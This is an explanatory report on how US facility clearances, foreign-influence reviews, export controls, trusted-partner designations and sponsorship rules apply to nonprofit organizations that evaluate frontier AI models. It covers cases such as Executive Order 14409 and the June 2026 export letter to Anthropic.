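# Facility clearances and foreign-influence rules for nonprofit AI evaluation organizations

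## What a facility clearance is and how it bears on AI evaluators

A facility clearance is the US government's finding that an organization may receive classified information. Despite the name, it applies to the organization rather than to a building. Facility clearances are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from a 1993 executive order and protects the classified information that agencies release to contractors, licensees and grantees, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026). The detailed requirements are in 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), or the NISPOM rule for short. The government keeps the current text online in the eCFR.

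The rule has begun to matter to AI evaluators, the outside organizations that test a developer's models or assess its safety claims. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments" (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The NIST unit that made the agreements, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers, but the national security evaluations it leads are unclassified (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). An evaluator doing classified work would probably also deal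 with the defense, energy or intelligence agencies that CAISSI coordinates with.

Suppose one of these agencies asks a donor-funded nonprofit to test a model in a classified setting. Three of the nonprofit's engineers still hold security clearances from earlier government jobs, but the nonprofit cannot yet do the work. Under the NISPOM rule, neither an organization nor its employees may have access to classified information until the government has found the organization itself eligible. The engineers' clearances will help later, but the government will still ask who runs the nonprofit, who chooses its board, and whether anyone abroad could influence it.

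### Clearing the organization, clearing people and storing material

The regulation's general term for the finding about an organization is "entity eligibility determination." Some agencies call a favorable determination a "facility clearance." Clearances are Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage an unauthorized disclosure could do to national security. Each level also covers the levels below it. Some categories of information have extra requirements, including Restricted Data (information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material) and sensitive compartmented information (intelligence held under special access controls). The government can also limit a determination to a single contract, agency or circumstance, so two cleared organizations may be eligible for access to different information.

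A personnel clearance is a separate finding that an individual is eligible for access to classified information. Even at a cleared organization, employees may see classified information only if they have a personnel clearance at the right level, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work. The organization's own clearance level also limits access, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works for a nonprofit cleared to Secret can receive nothing above Secret through that employer.

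Hiring people who already hold clearances saves time, because the government will normally accept an existing determination without a new investigation. It saves the most time when those people run the organization. The *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) warns of "significant time impacts" where essential managers lack valid clearances. But the rule limits clearance requests to the minimum number of people the work needs, and it forbids a nonprofit from building up "a cache of cleared employees" in case classified work turns up.

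A facility clearance also does not give individual staff members personnel clearances. For the organization to qualify, its senior management official, its facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program must hold personnel clearances, along with any other leaders the government identifies. Everyone else goes through the process individually, and only if the work requires it. A nonprofit of sixty people could hold a facility clearance and still have only five who may attend a classified briefing.

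A facility clearance does not by itself authorize an organization to keep classified material on its premises. The organization also needs a government requirement to hold the material and separate approval of its safeguards. Computers need separate authorization before they may process classified information, and an organization that runs such a system on its own site must appoint a cleared employee to manage the system's security. These requirements are a large part of the practical burden for an AI evaluator, because testing a model means running it, and the prompts, outputs and scores from a classified test may themselves be classified.

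Many evaluators could avoid that burden by working on someone else's site, but they would still need a facility clearance. AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for university export control officers, says that letting a sponsor host the classified work "would still require a non-possessing FCL", a facility clearance without permission to store classified material. Staff who work inside a government facility follow the host's security procedures, but their employer remains responsible for them.

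The NISPOM rule does not, however, limit an agency's power to give an individual access to classified information directly, under separate executive orders. An employee of an evaluator that has no clearance might therefore see classified information as an adviser to an agency, but that access would not extend to the evaluator.

A cleared organization also may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion. It can mention personnel clearances in job advertisements, but a nonprofit would find it hard to justify citing its facility clearance in a fundraising appeal under this rule.

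### Who makes the decision

Five cognizant security agencies share responsibility for the program. Their authority divides roughly by the kind of information.

| Agency | What it oversees |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Classified work for its own components and for the agencies that have agreements with it |
| Department of Energy | Restricted Data and related nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act |
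| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Classified information in its own programs |
| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence sources and methods, including sensitive compartmented information |
| Department of Homeland Security | A separate program for sharing classified information to protect critical infrastructure |

Most evaluators would deal with the Defense Department (which also uses the secondary name Department of War), and in practice with DCSA, its agency that runs the program day to day. DCSA processes and issues facility clearances and monitors whether holders remain eligible. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* expressly includes academic institutions as well as companies.

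The Commerce Department, where CAISSI sits, is not one of the five. The rule requires the heads of agencies outside the five to make agreements with the Secretary of Defense for industrial security services, so a clearance for classified work with CAISSI would ordinarily go through DCSA too. The same is true of work for the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, although access to intelligence information would also involve the Director of National Intelligence.

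The Department of Energy is the likeliest exception. Tests of whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon may involve Restricted Data, over which the Secretary of Energy keeps authority. Under the department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved in August 2026, its own industrial security providers decide on facility clearances and foreign influence. An evaluator with a final clearance from one agency should not have to repeat the process for another, since the rule provides for agencies to accept each other's determinations. It may still have to do so if one agency cannot acknowledge the clearance to another. A determination under the Homeland Security program does not count as a facility clearance and does not carry over.

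### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Whichever agency decides must consider whether the organization is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). 32 CFR 2004.34(a), available in the eCFR as *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, defines the term. An organization is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of classified work. The foreign interest may hold that power directly or indirectly, through shares, a contract or similar means.

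Two features of this definition matter a great deal for nonprofits. First, the regulation covers a foreign interest that "is not currently exercising the power, but could". Second, a foreign interest can have this power without owning shares. The listed means of exercising power include the ability to control or influence the appointment of even one member of the governing board, and the regulation gives boards of trustees as an example of such a board.

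Under the NISPOM rule, a "foreign interest" includes any foreign government, any legal entity organized under another country's laws, and any person who is not a U.S. citizen or national. A charitable foundation in London is a foreign interest, and so is a Canadian philanthropist who has lived in California for twenty years without becoming a U.S. citizen.

A foreign foundation's grant agreement might let it nominate one of an evaluator's nine trustees, a right it has never used. The unused right is still among the means listed in the definition, but the definition also requires that the foundation have power to "direct or decide" something that could endanger classified information or classified work. The agency judges whether one seat in nine gives the foundation that power. It weighs several factors together, including the source and extent of the foreign tie, any role of a foreign government,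 the sensitivity of the information and the organization's record of compliance.

A foreign gift can give the donor influence even with no conditions attached, though it looks like an easier case because the donor has no formal say. The eCFR text of the FOCI section lists ways to offset foreign influence, including reducing foreign-source income and showing that the organization could survive financially without foreign interests. These remedies suggest that money alone can be a source of influence. An evaluator that would have to close if one foreign donor left would therefore need to explain that dependence, even if the gift letter set no conditions.

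A finding of FOCI pauses the application. The agency must treat the organization as ineligible until measures are in place to offset or remove the foreign influence. In some cases the agency will conclude that no measure would be enough.

### How the rules apply to a nonprofit

Much of this process was designed for companies with owners, but a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Usually its board chooses its own successors or its members elect them, and its income comes largely from gifts and grants instead of sales and investment. Much of a corporate FOCI review examines who owns the voting stock and through what chain of parent companies, which has no direct equivalent in a nonprofit. Foreign interests could still influence a nonprofit through the power to appoint board members, the terms of grants, or its dependence on particular donors. The government treats measures against foreign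 control or influence separately from measures against foreign ownership, so a nonprofit will mostly deal with those for control or influence.

The required paperwork also fits corporations better than nonprofits. In its 2021 handbook, DCSA asks corporations for a stock ledger, which a nonprofit does not have. The handbook lists required documents for colleges and universities but not for other nonprofits, and it tells organizations with an unlisted structure to raise it with their DCSA representative. DCSA still requires a document that explains how the organization governs itself and what its officials may do. The guidance is several years old, but a nonprofit would be wise to have clear bylaws and board minutes ready in advance.

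Nonprofits can still be eligible for a facility clearance. Section 117.2 of the NISPOM rule applies to "industrial, educational, commercial, or other non-USG entities" that receive access to classified information, and the rule's definition of an entity includes societies, associations, institutions and grantees. A nonprofit that sells nothing to the government can be covered because the rule applies to grants, licenses and cooperative research and development agreements as well as ordinary contracts, from the first proposal to the end of the work. The rule treats a cleared grantee as a "contractor."

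Evaluators already use cooperative research agreements with CAISSI. Scale AI, a company, developed a test of 600 chemistry questions under one, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Under these agreements, the government may contribute staff, facilities and equipment but may not pay its partner. A nonprofit would therefore have to fund its side of the work itself, in most cases with donors' money. If the work were classified, the nationality of those donors would matter even more.

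The rule can also apply to an evaluator whose work requires no classified information, because "access" means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of such information. The rule applies if the evaluator's staff work where they could see or overhear classified information and reasonable physical measures cannot prevent it.

The Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE show that the nonprofit form is acceptable in practice. Both are nonprofit corporations that run federally funded research centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that these centers already maintain secure facilities, and proposes such centers as outside assessors of the government's AI evaluation standards. But both institutions are old and large and have long-standing government sponsors, so their example doesn't show that a young evaluator funded by philanthropy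 would find the process easy. Universities can also set up a separate entity to hold the clearance. The AUECO presentation lists a 501(c)(3), the usual form of US tax-exempt charity, as one option, provided it is independent enough of the university legally and financially.

### The order of decisions

An evaluator should take the questions in sequence, since the answer to an early one may make the rest unnecessary.

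1. Does the work require access to classified information? Much model testing does not, although the assessment of models' cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 is itself classified. A contract that merely calls for background checks, or for entry to a government building, does not justify a facility clearance.
2. If it does, who will sponsor the evaluator, given that an organization cannot apply for its own clearance?
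3. What foreign ties must the evaluator disclose on Standard Form 328, the government's certificate of foreign interests, and which of its leaders will need personnel clearances?
4. Do those ties amount to FOCI, and if so, what would the evaluator have to change in its board, its funding or its operations?
5. If no sponsor comes forward, or the changes would cost too much in money or independence, can the evaluator's people get access in some other way?

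## Which model access requires a clearance and which is limited by other rules

One testing project can involve several kinds of information. An evaluator's staff might use a developer's unreleased model, read test questions that an intelligence agency wrote, and draft a report on the model's scores. The questions may be classified even though the model is only a trade secret.

The evaluator should list everything its staff will see and check whether each item is classified. If any item is, the evaluator needs a facility clearance or some other arrangement with the government. If none is, it needs no clearance, but other rules may still bar some or all of its staff from access to the model. Those rules come from export law, the government's selection of trusted partners, defense contracts and developers' agreements, and more than one can apply to the same model.

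### When private information can be classified

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets the conditions for classifying national security information. An official with classification authority must make the decision, expect that unauthorized disclosure would damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The information must fall within one of the order's categories, which include intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. It must also belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced for it.

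This last condition keeps most of a developer's work outside the classification system. A company that trains a model with its own money owns the weights, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves. If the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, it might easily meet the other conditions, but the government neither produced nor owns it. The government also does not "control" it in the order's sense, which means the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information. An official therefore could not ordinarily classify such a model, however dangerous it was.

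An evaluator should expect to need a clearance to test a model if the government has a larger part in making it. An agency might pay a developer to build a model for it, in which case the weights would be information produced for the government. Or it might train a commercial model further on intelligence reports, which a user might then be able to extract. The evaluator should expect to need a clearance for the further-trained model even if anyone can use the commercial version.

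Evaluators with government funding have an extra duty under the order. A contractor or grantee that produces something it believes should be classified must protect the material and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which decides whether to classify it. This could happen to an evaluator working under a federal grant if a test revealed an unexpectedly serious capability.

Nuclear information falls under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. This information is restricted from the moment it exists, regardless of who owns it and without any official's decision, until the government removes it from the category. The government has removed a great deal. On a literal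 reading of the Act, a privately owned model's answer to a privately written question could be Restricted Data.

Courts have hardly tested how far this law reaches. In 1979 a federal district court temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether the law can bind private citizens in this way. Given that uncertainty, an evaluator should speak to the Department of Energy before it writes detailed questions about weapon design. It can write its own cybersecurity questions from public sources without much worry about classification.

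### Separating the model from the test

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new commercial model could help someone attack the electrical grid. The model belongs to its developer and is unclassified. But the agency's threat data, such as reports on how a foreign intelligence service breaks into utilities, is almost certainly classified, because disclosing it would reveal how the agency obtained it.

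Whether the test questions are classified depends on where they came from. Anyone who puts classified information into a new document must carry the classification over, so questions built from the classified threat data would be classified too. Questions that an evaluator wrote from published software flaws would be unclassified, even if they measured much the same skill.

It is harder to tell whether results are classified. A score on a public test is normally unclassified, but a score on a classified test may reveal what the test measured or how close the model came to a classified threshold. The 2009 order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something new. A list of the models that passed a classified threshold might therefore be classified even if all of them are sold to the public. Before the work starts, an evaluator should ask the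 agency for written classification guidance, including whether it may publish anything afterward.

These distinctions allow an agency and an outside organization to split the work. Anthropic described one such arrangement in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, tested the company's Claude models for nuclear risks. It then gave Anthropic's engineers a list of warning signs it was allowed to share, which they used to build a filter for dangerous conversations. A nonprofit could similarly run unclassified tests while an agency ran classified ones on the same model, but the nonprofit's staff would be unable to check whether their questions resembled the threats that worried the agency.

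### Classified testing under Executive Order 14409

The main public basis for classified model testing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sixty days to set up two things in consultation with other officials.

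The first is a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets a threshold. A model above the threshold is a covered frontier model, and the NSA director makes that determination. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term further. The definition includes only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping to design a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model for that reason.

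The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order places this period before the trusted partners' early access, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If the partners get the model before the public does, the government's head start over the public will be longer than its head start over the partners.

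Designating a model as a covered frontier model does not make it classified. The order allows for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements while the government has access to the model. A nonprofit that helped the NSA write or run the benchmark would need a clearance, but one that tested the same model under an agreement with its developer would not need one merely because the NSA had designated the model.

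The order gives outside evaluators no specific role. It provides for sharing the government's assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate," and an evaluator might try to get results this way. But the assessments come from a classified process, so the NSA would have to produce an unclassified version or share them only with researchers who have clearances.

### What the government has disclosed about the framework

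The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An exemption would reportedly leave many openly available models outside the vetting process (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Later in August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's part in the testing program but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

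Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices on September 1 to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the program, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding everything it had found. The government's index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31, and 28 records that identify trusted partners to AI labs.

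For the framework document and the trusted-partner records, the government cited an exemption that applies only to properly classified information, along with other exemptions. If they are properly classified, an outside evaluator might need a clearance just to read the program's rules, although participating developers presumably know at least some of them. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims in the documents it reviewed.

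The secrecy has also drawn criticism of the program's design. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors, but cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* goes further and proposes giving the lead evaluation role to CAISI, which has a supporting role under the order. The second proposal would probably help uncleared nonprofits more, since CAISI already works with private evaluators.

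### Testing through the Commerce Department

The May 2026 agreements between CAISI (now CAISSI) and three developers are the other publicly known arrangement for classified testing, but they also cover ordinary evaluations before and after a model's release. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so testers could see what the underlying model could do.

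An agreement can permit classified testing without making all the testing under it classified. NIST's announcement describes evaluators "from across government" taking part and giving feedback through a task force of agency experts, but it does not mention private evaluators in the classified tests. A nonprofit that wanted to join a classified test would have to find out which agency supplied the classified information and whether that agency had a use for outside help.

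CAISSI may not be able to offer much now. It has a budget of $10 million a year, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, may lead to more classified work. It directs the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include joint testing, research and development. An evaluator with expertise in securing models might have better prospects in this work than in the NSA's benchmarking, which few outsiders know anything about.

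### Export controls and deemed exports

An evaluator that does only unclassified work may still be unable to share some of it with some of its staff. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technology abroad, and they can also apply inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in an American office is a "deemed export", which the regulations treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The evaluator needs a license if it would need one to send the same technology or code to that country.

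The export regulations define "foreign person" more narrowly than the clearance rules do. They exclude US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum. Suppose an evaluator employs two Chinese citizens as engineers, one with a green card and one on a work visa. It may show controlled source code to the green card holder without a license, but showing the same code to the other engineer would be a deemed export to China. Neither engineer would ordinarily be eligible for a personnel clearance, which normally requires US citizenship.

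Export rules and facility clearance rules also treat organizations differently. A nonprofit incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person under the export rules, even if most of its money comes from a foundation in London. The same funding could be a serious obstacle to a facility clearance. An evaluator based in Britain would be a foreign person, and sending it controlled technology would be an ordinary export.

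Until June 2026 these rules had little effect on evaluators who used models over the internet. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A January 2025 rule extended controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. An evaluator would have had to consider deemed exports if a developer gave it source code or technical details of how a model worked, but would have had much less reason to if its staff only typed prompts and read the answers.

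### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that departed from this position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it shut off the models for everyone.

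The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for particular transactions. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department does not publish these letters, so a nonprofit using an affected model would probably learn of a restriction from the developer.

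The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that officials feared such diversion in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

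Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but they doubt that the law supports a restriction as broad as the letter's. The second ground is tied to specific countries, while the restriction covered every foreign person. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

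The department loosened the restriction on June 26. A second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not address Fable 5. Both models became available again on July 1 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

An evaluator's American staff therefore lost access to the models for two weeks, along with everyone else. From June 26 to July 1, access to Mythos 5 depended more on whether an evaluator was a trusted partner than on its testers' nationality. A partner's foreign employees could use the model, while an unlisted organization's American employees could not.

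It is unclear whether permanent residents could use the models during this episode. Mayer Brown describes the restriction as covering any "foreign person," a term that usually excludes green card holders in export law. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic described it as covering any "foreign national," which in ordinary speech includes them. If the department issues another such letter, an evaluator should get a written answer from the developer before letting permanent residents continue to use the models.

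Evaluators would also benefit from knowing in advance which employees can use which models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. An evaluator that can switch off access for individual employees may be able to keep a project going, but it would have to stop if the whole team shared one login.

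### Trusted partners

Developers used to decide who received early access to powerful models. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a small group through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could have the newest models, but a White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reprinted from CNBC).

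Events in June and July support the view that the government had considerable power over model access. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, at the administration's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had just happened to Anthropic. Yet Section 3 of the executive order expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

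A nonprofit that wants to become a trusted partner has very little guidance on how to qualify. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, it went to US organizations that operate and defend such infrastructure. An evaluator does not operate or defend infrastructure, so it would have to argue that independent testing makes innovation more secure.

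Bot Mutiny reports that the government justified withholding the 28 trusted-partner records by saying it had derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that selection starts with organizations that already have a relationship with a developer. No public application process is known, so an evaluator should probably ask the developer to put its name forward. That makes the evaluator dependent on the company it is supposed to assess, which could leave a critical evaluator off its list without giving a reason.

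The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody can properly judge an organization's eligibility when the title has no established criteria. It proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organization does. These could include a category for independent evaluators, but they would not necessarily settle how the government should treat a qualified evaluator with a large foreign donor. NIST would have to address that separately.

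The executive order contains no nationality or foreign-ownership test for trusted partners, and the June 26 letter shows that non-citizens could use at least one restricted model through a partner organization. But the unpublished framework may include such a test. Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would affect any evaluator that tests models for a foreign government.

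Being a trusted partner lets an organization use a model early, but doesn't give it the right to see the NSA's classified questions. An organization with a clearance may be eligible to see them even if it isn't on the list for the model.

### The proposed rule for unclassified defense contracts

On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed extending foreign-influence reviews to contractors that handle no classified information. The proposal would cover unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, and subcontracts above that amount at any level. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department estimates that it would affect 37,740 entities, nearly twenty times the number now subject to such reviews.

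An organization bidding on a covered contract would have to file an SF 328 with DCSA and identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The contracting officer would check its status before awarding the contract. If the department found a risk that the bidder could reduce, the bidder would have to agree to the necessary measures at award and carry them out within 90 days. It would then have three business days to report any change that might bring it under foreign influence.

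These duties resemble those of a cleared organization, but the nonprofit would have to meet them without receiving a clearance, and for work its staff could discuss openly. An evaluator that turned down classified projects to avoid a review of its donors might still face one when it bid for a large unclassified contract.

Pillsbury lists no exception for nonprofits, so a nonprofit bidder should assume that the rule would apply to it. The requirement would not apply to grants or cooperative agreements, because the proposal would amend the regulation that governs the department's purchases, and grants and cooperative agreements come under separate regulations. A $6 million research contract could therefore trigger the requirement, while a grant of the same size for the same research would not.

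The proposal also has an exception for commercial products and services, which might cover an evaluator that sells a standard testing service to many customers. The department could override the exception if it found a potential risk to national security or sensitive data, and testing a powerful unreleased model might well pose such a risk. Many nonprofit evaluators will never sign a defense contract of this size. The proposal is not binding until the department issues a final rule, so evaluators that might sign such a contract should check the *Federal Register* before they bid.

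### Private agreements with developers

Much independent model testing happens under agreements between an evaluator and a developer, without a government contract. For example, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces on the way to an answer. METR did not need a facility clearance to test the model or read the traces.

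In a February 2026 description of its safeguards, METR says developers, governments and other research organizations sometimes give it access to nonpublic models and proprietary information. It checks new employees' backgrounds and references and gives them individual confidentiality training, in which a colleague asks them awkward questions to see how they respond. METR does not mention a nationality test.

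METR also limits what its own employees can see. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers, and they work from a separate, secret copy of METR's testing code. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets continuing feedback from outside specialists.

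These arrangements resemble parts of a clearance system, especially the rule that people should see only what their work requires. They have no standing under the NISPOM rule, and a government agency could not accept them in place of a facility clearance. But they could help in an export-control emergency. METR controls access to each model person by person, so it could presumably remove the affected employees from one evaluation without shutting it down.

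Developers also control which version of a model an evaluator receives. The public version usually has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, so an evaluator measuring the model's underlying abilities may need a version without them. Government testers at CAISI often received such versions. A private evaluator has to negotiate for one, and the developer can set any vetting conditions that employment and discrimination law allow.

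Access under a private agreement can still involve the government. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said it had told the government which partners were participating. An evaluator joining a similar preview should expect the developer to name it to the government, and should ask beforehand whether it will also have to provide information about its staff or donors.

### Rules and nationality tests by type of access

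| Type of access | Governing rule | Nationality test |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat data, test questions or results | Executive Order 13526 and the NISPOM rule | Individuals normally need US citizenship for a clearance, and the government reviews the organization's foreign ties |
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act and Department of Energy rules | Individuals normally need US citizenship for a clearance, and the department reviews the organization's foreign ties |
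| Export-controlled technology or source code | Export Administration Regulations | US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum need no license; others may |
| A model under a company-specific export letter | The letter to the developer | Depends on the letter; the June 2026 letter covered foreign persons worldwide, with later exemptions |
| Early access to a covered frontier model as a trusted partner | Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework | None in the order; the framework's terms are unknown |
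| Unclassified defense contract above $5 million | Proposed defense acquisition rule | The department would review the organization's foreign ties |
| Unreleased model under a private agreement | The developer's terms, plus any export controls | The developer decides; METR's published safeguards include none |

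## Finding a sponsor and meeting the basic conditions

An evaluator that needs classified information for its work must find a sponsor to request a facility clearance for it. Under 32 CFR 117.9(a)(10) (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*), an organization "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination." The sponsor can be a government contracting activity (an agency office that awards contracts) or a contractor that already has a clearance.

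The government must also have a real need for the evaluator to see classified information. A nonprofit does not qualify if it only wants a clearance to be ready for possible future work. The sponsor can request the clearance as soon as the evaluator needs classified access to take part, even during the competition before the contract is awarded. For example, if an agency's call for proposals had a classified annex on foreign cyberattacks, the agency could sponsor a nonprofit so that it could read the annex and bid.

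### Possible sponsors

The Commerce Department is an obvious sponsor to approach first because CAISI, its AI center, already works with private evaluators and understands what they do. Section 117.9 allows sponsorship under an agreement as well as a contract, so a cooperative research agreement could be enough. But CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, so the department might have no need for classified work that would justify a sponsorship request. The center also has a small budget and no permanent leader, which makes it a doubtful partner for a process that can take many months.

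A defense or energy agency is more likely to have a classified need, and it can hire the evaluator directly. But getting the agency to act is difficult. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), written for the Defense Department, drew on interviews and questionnaires from contractors, universities and industry groups. Six interviewees suggested that contracting staff were not prepared to sponsor newcomers or did not know how. Some officials were too busy or had no training, and others preferred to leave sponsorship to large contractors.

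Much of the trouble comes from DD Form 254, on which an agency specifies the classified access and safeguards a contract requires. The form is the usual evidence that an organization needs a clearance, but interviewees from companies of all sizes told MITRE that agencies rarely provide it before awarding a contract. One described spending weeks or months correcting an agency's drafts. MITRE interviewed few officials, so these accounts mainly reflect the applicants' side. Still, an evaluator would be wise to offer its agency contact a draft of the form along with its technical proposal.

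A cleared research body, such as an FFRDC or a university, could bring the evaluator in as a subcontractor. Interviewees suggested that contractors handle sponsorship more efficiently than agencies, and an experienced sponsor can teach a newcomer how to run a security program. But contractors have an incentive to choose subcontractors that already have clearances. Smaller companies said that they accepted lower margins and that sponsors could gain access to their intellectual property. For an evaluator, that property would include unpublished test questions. The research body might also want to do the testing itself.

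A cleared AI developer could sponsor an evaluator if the testing was part of a classified government contract the developer held, but not merely because it wanted an outside opinion on its product. It would also need a clearance at least as high as the evaluator's, since a prime contractor may not be cleared to a lower level than its subcontractors. The developer has the model, and probably the money and a strong reason to get the work started. The main objection is the conflict of interest.

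### When the sponsor is the organization under evaluation

Section 117.9 does not prohibit a developer from sponsoring its own evaluator. DCSA decides whether to grant and maintain the clearance, so the developer cannot withdraw it itself. But DCSA may terminate a clearance when the holder no longer needs classified information. If a developer's subcontract is an evaluator's only classified work and the developer ends it after a bad test result, the evaluator would lose the income and might then lose the clearance.

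MITRE found a similar imbalance in ordinary defense subcontracting. It recommended that the department study how much information sponsors demand and how far they control a subcontractor's access to the government. It did not look at evaluators that test their own sponsors. Federal procurement rules do address conflicts of interest that could bias a contractor's judgment, so the evaluator should raise the problem with the agency's contracting officer before it signs. It could ask for terms such as these:

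- The agency approves the test plan and receives the results directly from the evaluator.
- Payment depends on completing the tests, whatever they find.
- The developer may end the subcontract early only for listed reasons and with the agency's consent.
- The developer may point out factual errors in a draft but may not change its conclusions, and only the government decides what is classified.
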